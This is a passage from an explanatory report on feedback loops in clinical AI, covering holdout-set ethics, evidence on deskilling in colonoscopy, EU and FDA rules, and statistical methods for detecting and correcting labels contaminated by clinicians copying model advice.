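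Clinical trials involve a similar conflict, which researchers usually justify by equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. That justification doesn't seem to apply to a holdout set. If the score helps patients, withholding it makes them worse off, and if it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to use it. Chislett and colleagues answer that a trial is meant to gain knowledge, whereas a holdout set is meant to keep a working service from deteriorating. That purpose explains why the hospital wants a holdout set, but it doesn't reduce the loss to the patients in it.

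Hospitals often don't know whether a score helps. Hundreds of them deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which did poorly in an outside evaluation. When the benefit is unproven, equipoise may well exist, and a random holdout can also serve as a trial. Chislett and colleagues note that any later difference in outcomes between the two groups would measure the effect of using the score. They cite a randomised Welsh study of the introduction of an emergency-admission score in general practice.

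Consent is harder to resolve. UK patients don't necessarily have to consent before researchers train a model on their records, though they can opt out, and doctors don't need consent to consult a model. But withholding a score serves other people's interests, so Chislett and colleagues think it may ethically require consent. Asking for it would probably spoil the sample, because people who agree tend to differ from those who don't. The choice of sampling method therefore involves a compromise:

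- **Random individuals** give the most representative data and spread the burden evenly, but they don't choose to take part.
- **Random hospitals or areas** let each doctor treat all patients alike, but a patient's care then depends on where they live, and a few areas may not represent the country.
- **Volunteers** know what they are giving up and can withdraw, but a model trained on them may work badly for groups that rarely volunteer. Doctors might also put pressure on patients to join.

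Honesty is another concern, because a patient who knows that the hospital uses a score may reasonably expect to have one. Chislett and colleagues reply that the doctor can still assess the patient's risk and that every treatment remains available. The missing score may therefore not be vital, but this doesn't excuse misleading a patient who asks about it.

How much these objections matter depends on what the model predicts. Chislett and colleagues contrast the Epic Sepsis Model with SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates a patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. General practitioners see SPARRA scores monthly and consider many other things, so a missing score is unlikely to cause serious or immediate harm. The sepsis model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues conclude that withholding those scores would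 be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

Hospitals with the most urgent predictions are in a difficult position, because the more harm a missing score would do, the more harm an inaccurate one is likely to do too. Chislett and colleagues think a hospital can make a case for a holdout without consent if the predicted event poses no immediate serious danger and the patients aren't in a vulnerable state, but they don't offer a general rule. They also warn that this could damage trust in the health service, and call for research with patients and clinicians first.

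The second design avoids most of these problems because every patient's doctor sees the advice before treatment. Its main drawbacks are the doctor's time and a short delay, which could matter in an emergency. An organisation whose labels are diagnoses or other judgements therefore has little reason to use the first design.

### Whether the held-out cases are really clean

An expert who doesn't see the advice for one case has still learned from the advice on thousands of others. In the face-judging experiment described earlier, a biased network shifted even the answers that people gave before seeing the network's answers. The second design stores answers of this kind as labels.

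Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recognise that doctors might learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients without one. They treat any lasting change this causes as one more reason that risks drift over time. That is fair for a risk score, which is meant to predict outcomes under current ordinary care. It is less reassuring for diagnoses, because when a doctor has learned a mistake from the model, the held-out label will look like independent confirmation of that mistake.

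One remedy is to have some doctors see only held-out patients, as when a hospital randomises by site. This works if the doctors' old habits fade before the study period begins. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also suggest giving held-out patients a score based only on expert opinion, without telling doctors which patients are held out. That would stop doctors from working differently on held-out cases, but the expert score is itself advice, so this approach would suit a risk model better than a diagnostic one.

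#### Loss of unaided skill

Experts might also get worse at working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. After that, the exam date determined at random whether a doctor used the tool, so the unassisted exams resembled a holdout set of the first kind.

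Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted exams in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted exams in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If their skill fell that much, they would wrongly label many more patients as free of adenomas in the later exams.

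The study was observational, and the patients differed before and after. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall more striking. The decline remained after adjustment for sex, age and several other factors. But Zhou notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and that it isn't clear whether all the later unassisted patients had been randomly assigned.

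Workload is another possible explanation. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urges caution about blaming AI alone. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool was introduced, so doctors may have been more rushed.

Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 exams before, during and after they used an AI tool. The researchers measured the share of exams in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

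| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results had changed significantly. A modest loss remains possible, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The tool also did not significantly change experienced doctors' results while they were using it, so they may have relied on it too little for their skills to fade.

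In the second, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single centre put AI in half its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Unassisted detection did not decline over the three years, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. This arrangement lasted much longer than the Norwegian trial and was closer to the Polish one, because doctors had both kinds of room available throughout.

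The combined evidence that AI erodes unaided skill in colonoscopy is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats the Polish result as a finding from a single study with a limited design. But none of the three studies can show what would happen over a whole career, or to trainees who have never worked without AI. A hospital with a long-running holdout can watch for skill loss by occasionally giving doctors a few old cases with well-established answers.

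Experts may also work differently when they know they have no AI advice. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI detection. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark polyps might search less thoroughly on an unassisted day, or more thoroughly because nothing else will catch a mistake. Either way, the held-out label would differ from the one the same doctor would have given before the hospital had a model.

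### Blind second readings and later outcomes

An organisation can also leave the original decision alone and get an independent label afterwards. In a blind second reading, another expert judges the stored case without seeing the advice or the first decision. The first expert still has the advice when deciding the patient's care, and the second can read the case when there is time. The organisation can also use this method on cases already collected, which neither holdout design allows.

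Having a second expert judge the case from the record works best when the record contains nearly everything the first expert used, as with a mammogram, a video or a written text. It works less well for a breathless patient whose doctor also listened to her chest. The record must also not reveal the first expert's answer. A second expert who sees antibiotics on the drug chart, for example, can easily guess what the first doctor diagnosed.

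A second reader is as fallible as the first, but the organisation can ask several and take the majority answer. If three readers are each right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The gain is smaller if all three tend to misread the same images, or if all three have spent years working with the same model.

Outcomes confirmed later don't depend on anyone's reading of the original image. A biopsy can show that a suspicious area was harmless, and a cancer that appears between two screening rounds can show that every reader missed something. A second reading might not catch such a miss, because the second reader may overlook the same faint sign.

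Such outcomes are slow to arrive and often rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women. Cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 of every 1,000 women whose radiologists used AI and 1.76 of every 1,000 whose radiologists did not, or about 175 cancers in total. These were enough to show that AI-supported screening did not miss substantially more cancers, but they would be a small training set for teaching a model to recognise cancers it had missed.

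Advice can still influence which outcomes are confirmed. If the model flags a woman and her radiologists recall her, a biopsy may reveal a small cancer. If it doesn't flag her, the same cancer may go undetected for years while she is recorded as healthy. A sensible approach is therefore to collect blind readings for a random sample of mammograms soon after screening and correct them as confirmed outcomes arrive. Neither blind readings nor confirmed outcomes can replace the first design when advice changes the outcome itself, because a second reader can't observe what would have happened under different treatment.

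### What the rules require

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement to hold out unadvised cases. It covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release and requires "appropriate mitigation measures" for any feedback loops that remain, but doesn't specify the measures. A holdout set would be one way to comply, but a developer could argue for another.

According to the National Law Review, the obligation does not apply yet because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The deadline is now December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, migration. For AI built into regulated products, it is August 2028. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among these products, so most diagnostic models will probably have the later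 deadline.

Even then, some medical systems might be subject to lighter requirements. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says the Commission should be able to limit some AI Act requirements where existing product law protects people equally well. It is not yet known whether this will affect the rule on feedback loops.

Article 15(4) doesn't make clear whether it covers periodic retraining. On a narrow reading, a system "continues to learn" only if it updates itself while in use, which would exclude a model that a clinic freezes and replaces once a year. On a broader reading, a product retrained each year on data from its own use is still learning after release. The rule's purpose favours the broader reading, since biased outputs can reach the next version's training data just as easily through a yearly batch.

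A developer who escaped that rule could still have a more general duty, because the same article requires every high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a matter of robustness and counts them among the causes of distribution shift, a change in data that can make a model less reliable. The technical standards may settle the question. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them, and that developers who follow them will be presumed to comply.

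The Act also calls for developers to monitor their systems after release, partly to address risks from systems that continue to learn, according to a recital reproduced by the AI Act Explorer. Checking a system's outputs against advised decisions would do little to reveal a feedback loop, because people who copy the system's advice inflate its scores.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has nonbinding guidance on reference standards and planned changes. In its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the agency warns against judging a new test by a standard that uses the test's own result. This warning also applies to AI-advised decisions.

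Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, citing a 2019 FDA proposal, warned that letting developers update models without new approval could allow biases from retraining to go unnoticed. In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer describes planned changes and how it will retrain and test each version. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission.

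Neither FDA document specifically requires a holdout set. A plan to test each new version against advised decisions would conflict with the 2007 advice, but a plan to train on those decisions and test against an independent standard might not.

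## Detecting and correcting contaminated labels

An organisation that has stored advised decisions for years can start collecting clean cases now, but it must still decide what to do with the old ones. Discarding them all would remove the contamination but also most of the evidence about recent patients. Whether it has a better option depends largely on what it logged.

### What to log for each case

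| Item | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Model version | Links each label to the model that could have influenced it |
| Advice, including the score and the threshold | Allows a comparison of cases just above and just below the threshold |
| Whether and when the expert saw the advice | Separates advised decisions from those the expert had already made |
| First decision, before the advice | Approximates the unaided judgement |
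| Final decision | Shows whether the expert moved towards the advice |

If an organisation records decisions both before and after people see the AI's advice, it can estimate the copying rate directly. Suppose doctors' first answers disagree with the advice for 290 of 1,000 patients, and the doctors then switch to the advice for 116 of those 290. The copying rate, *k*, is 116/290, or 40%, although some doctors may have switched because they looked at the evidence again.

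The first decision is on record only if the software collected it before displaying the advice. Missing scores are easier to recover. An organisation that kept its old models and the data as they stood at the time can run the models again, but this won't show whether anyone looked at the scores.

Current standards for health records require less than this. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a trial-use guide from a body that sets standards for exchanging health data, requires a tag on every record that AI has influenced. The tag doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. A separate, optional provenance record holds the model version, time, inputs and human reviewer. HL7 doesn't list a decision made before the advice among that record's details, so a hospital could follow the guide and still be unable to estimate *k*.

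### A rise in the share of positive labels the model predicted

If doctors copy a model's alarms, more of the positive labels will belong to patients whom the model flagged. In 2020, Adam and colleagues proposed testing for this by comparing the share before launch, *r*₁, with the share after it, *r*₂:

*t* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / (*s*ₚ·√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

*s*ₚ = √(((*n*₁ − 1)·*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)·*s*₂²) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2))

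*n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of positive labels in the two periods. Each of those labels counts as 1 if the model predicted it and 0 if not, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of these values. A large negative *t* means the share of positive labels that the model predicted has risen by more than chance would easily explain.

Suppose a model catches 60% of positive cases and has a false positive rate of 10%. In a silent trial with 2,000 patients, 200 of them positive, it predicts 120 of the 200 positive labels. After launch, the model raises 180 false alarms among another 2,000 similar patients. Doctors record half of these as positive and label every other patient correctly. The file then has 290 positive labels, of which the model predicted 210, so the share it predicted has risen from 60% to 72%. The value of *t* is −2.9, and chance alone would produce so large a difference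 less than 1% of the time. With a quarter as many patients, *t* would be about −1.45, and the hospital could easily miss the change.

In simulations with the intensive-care records, the test needed between 20 and 60 new cases in five of six settings and 440 in the other. The smaller numbers are probably optimistic for a real hospital. Twenty cases would include only about two deaths and four false alarms, and Adam and colleagues shuffled the records, which removed any change in patients over time. Even with early detection, the model's false positive rate had already risen from 20% to 46% in one setting, where it had learned from only 100 records.

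A rise may also occur because the hospital is admitting patients whose illness is easier to recognise, has changed its coding, or has repaired a faulty data feed. The model's correct alarms may also be leading doctors to find real cases they used to miss, in which case the labels have improved. Running the same model silently at a second hospital would help rule out changes that affect both hospitals, but it would not help rule out this improvement in detection.

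The test can also miss a loop when opposing effects cancel out. In the earlier example of patients at risk of dying, successful treatment lowered the share of deaths that the model had flagged from 80% to 74%, while needless palliative care raised it to 84%. A hospital where both happened might see no change. Ordinary monitoring tools are even less likely to help, because they typically check whether a model fits new data less well, and people copying the model's advice makes it appear to fit better.

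The comparison also requires labels from before launch and the same version of the model for both periods. An organisation whose first model has been running for ten years may have neither the labels nor the model.

### A jump at the alert threshold

Patients who score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical, but software with a threshold of 0.5 warns doctors only about the second group. If the share of patients with a positive label jumps at the threshold, the warning is the likely cause. Economists and statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

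Suppose that doctors on their own would diagnose pneumonia in half the patients who score close to the threshold of 0.5, and that they copy the advice 40% of the time (*k* = 0.4). If the screen shows "no pneumonia" below the threshold, 30% of patients just below it will have a pneumonia label, compared with 70% just above it. The jump equals *k*, here 40 percentage points, whatever the doctors' unaided rate. If the screen is blank below the threshold, the shares are 50% and 70%, a jump of only 20 points, because copying a warning changes the label only when the doctor would otherwise have recorded a negative.

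This test works on old records and needs no labels from before launch, but it needs the model's scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper on evaluating predictive algorithms, notes that organisations may have to make a special effort to record scores, and that the usual design assumes that crossing the threshold determines the treatment. Here, the equivalent assumption is that crossing the threshold determines what the doctor sees. If doctors also see the score itself, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 will influence them almost equally, and there may be no jump at the threshold even if they rely heavily on the model.

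A jump also gives no information about patients far from the threshold, including those about whom the model is confidently wrong. It doesn't show whether the changed labels are worse either, because a correct warning can also produce a jump.

A hospital may score a patient many times and then analyze only the highest score, since it shows whether the patient ever triggered an alert. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows that this can be misleading if an early alert changes the patient's care and therefore the later scores. In one of the paper's examples, alerts reduce the risk of a bad outcome by four percentage points, but an analysis using the highest score shows a one-point increase.

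The two sides of the threshold no longer contain similar patients. Some patients just above it had a first score that barely triggered an alert, and their second score would have been much higher if nobody had treated them. There are no such patients just below it, because a high second score would have triggered its own alert. Looking only at scores closer to the threshold doesn't help, and neither does adjusting for other patient characteristics.

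Analysts often check that the number of patients doesn't jump at the threshold. Hait proves, for a model with two scores, that passing this check rules out the bias if alerts only lower later scores or only raise them. If alerts raise some later scores and lower others, there may be no jump even though the estimate is wrong, as in the example above. Using each patient's first score gives the right answer if early and late alerts have the same effect, which is another reason to log every score with its time. The paper studies patients' outcomes, but the same problem would arise with recorded diagnoses.

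### Randomly hidden advice

The most reliable test is to hide the advice for some randomly chosen patients and compare how often the labels agree with the model in each group. If the rate is 85.5% when doctors see the advice and 71% when they don't, *k* is 50%, by the same calculation as for a silent trial. Changes in coding or in the mix of patients affect both groups equally, and the comparison covers every score instead of only those near the threshold. The test needs a fair number of cases, since with 400 patients in each group the 95% range for *k* would still run from about 34% to 62%.

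The main assumption is that doctors treat the hidden cases as they would without a model. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a 2025 paper on trials of algorithmic advice, warns that an experiment's design can cause cognitive biases. For example, a doctor who usually sees warnings might take a blank screen as reassurance, so the software should tell the doctor when it has hidden the advice.

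Hiding the advice today measures how much doctors currently copy it, which may differ from how much they copied it when they created the old labels. To check the old labels, the organisation needs fresh readings of a random sample of old cases. Philippov and colleagues, in their work on dictionary senses, suggest such checks, including reviewing random items that no model had disputed and repeating reviews without highlighting the models' preferred answers.

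Fresh readings can also show whether the wrong labels resemble the model's mistakes. In the earlier example with 180 wrong labels per 1,000 patients, the model had also been wrong about 15% of the patients the clerk mislabeled at random, compared with 43% of those mislabeled when doctors copied the model. A high percentage doesn't prove copying, because doctors and models can make the same mistakes independently. A rise from the percentage before the model's launch would be stronger evidence.

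### Removing suspect cases

Once an organisation has evidence of a loop, the simplest correction is to drop the labels that the model could have changed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new patients are truly positive. The model flags 70 of them and 180 of the other 900. Doctors label all 100 true cases as positive, but they also label half of the 180 false alarms as positive. The file then has 190 positive labels, 90 of them false.

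| Rule | Real positives left | False positive labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 90 |
| Drop every patient the model flagged | 30 | 0 |
| Drop 90 positive labels at random | 53 | 47 |

The random rule removes 90 positive labels because the share of positives has risen from its usual 10% to 19%. This brings the total back to normal, but 47% of the remaining positive labels are still false. The rule also assumes that the true share hasn't changed, so it would discard real cases in a bad flu season.

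A third option is to drop the flagged patients with the lowest scores, on the theory that a well-calibrated model is most likely to be wrong about them.

Adam and colleagues tested all three in their 2020 simulations. Dropping every flagged patient worked best, coming closest to an ideal method that removed only the false labels. Dropping positive labels at random was nearly as good, and dropping the lowest scores was worse than random. One likely reason is that this rule keeps the mistakes the model is most confident about. The order was the same whether the model's initial false positive rate was 20% or 5%.

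Dropping every flagged patient works without identifying which labels are wrong, but in the example it discards 70% of the real positives, and only 4% of the remaining patients are positive. The new data also include no patients with high scores, so the next model can learn about high-risk patients only from older records. The remedy tried for CHARTwatch removed only flagged patients without a bad outcome. This kept the real positives but made flagging appear to guarantee a bad outcome.

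Some of the benefit in the simulations may have been unrelated to the feedback loop. Adam and colleagues found that dropping flagged patients raised the AUC even when all the labels were correct, and they warn that the result depends heavily on the data. In their simulations, only false alarms could change labels. If doctors also copy the model's negative predictions, the labels of the unflagged patients whom this rule keeps would be contaminated too, and the clinic would have no obviously safe group to train on.

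### Valuing and reweighting individual cases

More selective methods estimate which labels are harming the model. Leave-one-out valuation trains the model with and without a given case and compares the results on a validation set. Data Shapley instead averages the effect of adding the case to every possible subset of the others. Even with 20 cases, each one has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, such subsets, so researchers use approximations.

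In 2022, Adam and colleagues tested both methods, along with dropping low-confidence cases, on two datasets outside medicine. The label errors were either random or created by a feedback loop.

| Data | Random errors | Errors from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | All three methods beat chance | Harder to find; dropping low-confidence cases did best |
| Predicting credit risk | Dropping low-confidence cases did best; the other two were no better than chance | No method beat chance |

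The researchers estimated the value of only 200 new cases at a time, and the credit dataset has only 1,000 people, so a larger test might give better results. But the methods needed too much computing for them to run this comparison on the intensive-care records.

Reweighting keeps every case but gives some of them less influence. At each training step, the method calculates how a case would change the model and whether that change would reduce the model's errors on a clean validation set. Cases that would increase those errors get a weight of zero. On the intensive-care records, only dropping every flagged patient worked better. But when there was no loop, reweighting did worse than ordinary retraining because the model learned more slowly from new data. A hospital should therefore look for evidence of a loop before using reweighting.

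### Adjusting for a known error rate

A much cheaper method changes the probability that training compares with each label. If *p* is the model's estimate that a patient is truly positive, and a share *α* of negative patients receive a positive label by mistake, then

probability of a positive label = *p* + (1 − *p*)·*α*

For a patient with a true risk of 10% and an *α* of 10%, this adjustment gives 19%. If 19% of such patients have positive labels, the model can fit the labels while estimating the true risk as 10%. Adam and colleagues took the adjustment from work by Hausman and other economists on survey respondents who give false answers. They set *α* to the model's false positive rate, *f*, because they assumed that every false alarm became a label. With partial copying, *α* would be *k*·*f*.

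The adjustment came third on the intensive-care records, behind reweighting, and was less effective on the income data. Adam and colleagues recommend it because it is easy to add and works alongside other methods.

The formula is weak because it uses one error rate for everyone. In the example with 1,000 patients, *α* is 0.5 × 20%, or 10%, but all the errors are among the 250 patients the model flagged. Of those patients, 28% are truly positive and 64% have a positive label. Solving the formula for *p* gives (0.64 − 0.10)/0.90, or 60%, which is still more than twice the true figure. For the other 750, the formula gives a negative number, although 4% of them are truly positive.

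A hospital that has logged the alerts could use separate rates for flagged and unflagged patients. For flagged patients, *α* is *k*, and (0.64 − 0.50)/0.50 gives the correct 28%. For unflagged patients, *α* is zero. The simulations did not test this correction, which depends on a good estimate of how often doctors copy false alarms in particular.

### Why copied errors evade label audits

Most methods for finding wrong labels assume that a model trained on the data will usually predict a different label where the recorded one is wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, a 2025 comparison, calls confident learning a staple of the field. This method trains models on part of the data, uses them to predict labels for the rest, and flags cases where a model predicts a different label with high confidence.

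This works for random errors, which leave most labels in any group of similar patients correct. But in the earlier example, copying left 52% of the labels wrong for patients whose heart failure looked like pneumonia. A model trained on those labels would tend to flag the correct 48% as errors, and "correcting" them would make the contamination worse.

Audits of other datasets show similar difficulties. *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, a 2026 paper on mislabelled data, finds that confident learning misses many wrong labels, especially once the errors have made the model worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in which about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, often in a consistent direction. Of the documents labelled "letter" that reviewers relabelled, 84% were memos. Models trained on the collection learned to make these mistakes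 with high confidence, so the researchers concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. The review took seven volunteers about two years.

A newer method might do better. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) examine which of a model's internal numbers each training case would change, and compare that pattern with the average pattern for each label. If it fits another label better, the method flags the case. This still works after the model has learned to repeat almost all the wrong labels.

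The study's closest test to a feedback loop changed 40% of the labels in certain image classes to a similar class, such as from trucks to cars. The audit ranked wrong labels above right ones with an AUC of 0.99 on a ten-class dataset and 0.94 on a hundred-class dataset, compared with 0.92 and 0.69 for confident learning. But most images in each class kept the right label, and an earlier model's mistakes did not determine which labels changed. None of the other errors in the study came from copied advice either.

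The results on people's own mistakes are less encouraging. In one dataset, the audit found 39% of the wrong labels on images that nearly everyone classified correctly, but only 11% to 18% on images people found harder. Copied errors are probably common on hard cases too. If a patient's heart failure looks like pneumonia, the case might fit the pneumonia pattern well enough that the audit misses the wrong label.

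*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for errors in the data used to test language models by comparing many models' answers to each question. It found that 81% of the items it flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. It traced the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes inherited from older datasets and ambiguous questions.

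*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a faster relative of Data Shapley, flagged 450 of 8,552 human preference labels. One language model classified 191 of them as errors, but only 38 remained when three models had to agree. Using language models as judges would be even riskier if a language model had advised the people who made the original choices, because the judges might share its mistakes.

An audit that works well on other kinds of errors, even systematic ones, won't necessarily find errors that people copied from the AI's advice. The 2022 simulations are therefore still the more direct evidence on feedback loops.

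### Correcting an estimate with a small clean sample

An organisation can correct an accuracy estimate without finding the individual wrong labels. It takes a random sample of its advised cases, obtains clean labels for them, and measures how much the model's score changes. It then applies the same change to the score on the full set:

corrected accuracy = accuracy on all advised labels + average of (clean score − advised score) on the shared cases

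Each shared case scores 1 if the model's answer matches the label and 0 if not. Suppose the model agrees with 85.5% of 10,000 advised labels. The clinic chooses 400 of these cases at random and establishes the correct diagnosis for each.

| The 400 shared cases | Matches the clean label | Doesn't match the clean label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the advised label | 298 | 46 | 344 |
| Doesn't match the advised label | 24 | 32 | 56 |
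| Total | 322 | 78 | 400 |

The model matches 344 advised labels (86.0%) but 322 clean ones (80.5%), so the average difference is −5.5 percentage points. The corrected accuracy is 85.5% − 5.5%, or 80.0%.

The same 400 cases can correct a new model's score. In the earlier comparison, a challenger that was 90% accurate scored only 76% against advised labels, well below the incumbent. Its average difference would be about +14 points, and adding that to its score would put the challenger ahead of the incumbent.

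Correcting the bias doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. The margin of error is about ±4.1 points, slightly worse than the ±3.9 from using the 400 clean cases alone. In 70 of those 400 cases, the model's score differs between the two kinds of label, so the advised labels add more noise than information. If the scores differed in only 20 cases, 16 in one direction and 4 in the other, the margin would shrink to about ±2.3 points. Getting that margin from clean cases alone would take nearly three times as many of them.

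The clinic can also give the advised labels less weight. The advised score is 0.5 points lower on the full set than on the sample, and the clinic subtracts only part of that difference from the clean score of 80.5%. The best weight in this example is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 80.3% with a margin of ±3.6 points.

The clean labels must be correct diagnoses, because doctors' unaided judgements would move the estimate towards 71%. The sample must also be random. If the clinic deliberately includes more disputed cases, it has to give each one proportionally less weight.

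A small sample can also contain too few cases of one kind. In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, the AI was 77.8% accurate on the 27 clear images, the same as if it had always given the more common answer.

A corrected estimate doesn't repair the labels themselves. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, offer a way to decide which ones to replace. Their method combines cheap labels from any source with expert labels, which it treats as correct:

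1. Rank the cases by how uncertain their cheap labels are.
2. Obtain expert labels for a small random sample.
3. Use the sample to calculate, for each possible cut-off, an upper limit on the number of errors among the less uncertain cases.
4. Keep the cheap labels up to the point where that limit would exceed the acceptable total, and send the remaining cases to experts.

A clinic with 10,000 advised labels and a target of at most 5% errors might be able to keep the 6,000 least uncertain labels, because they probably contain no more than 500 errors. Experts would then relabel the other 4,000. The limit holds with whatever probability the clinic chooses, such as 95%, even if the uncertainty ranking is poor. But if doctors have copied many of the model's confident mistakes, the sample will reveal errors among the least uncertain labels, and experts will have to relabel far more cases.

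The method limits how many errors remain but not which cases they affect. If most of the 500 errors involved heart-failure patients whom the old model had misdiagnosed with pneumonia, the next model could still learn the same mistake, even with 95% of the labels correct. The clinic would need to check such groups separately, with enough clean cases in each.
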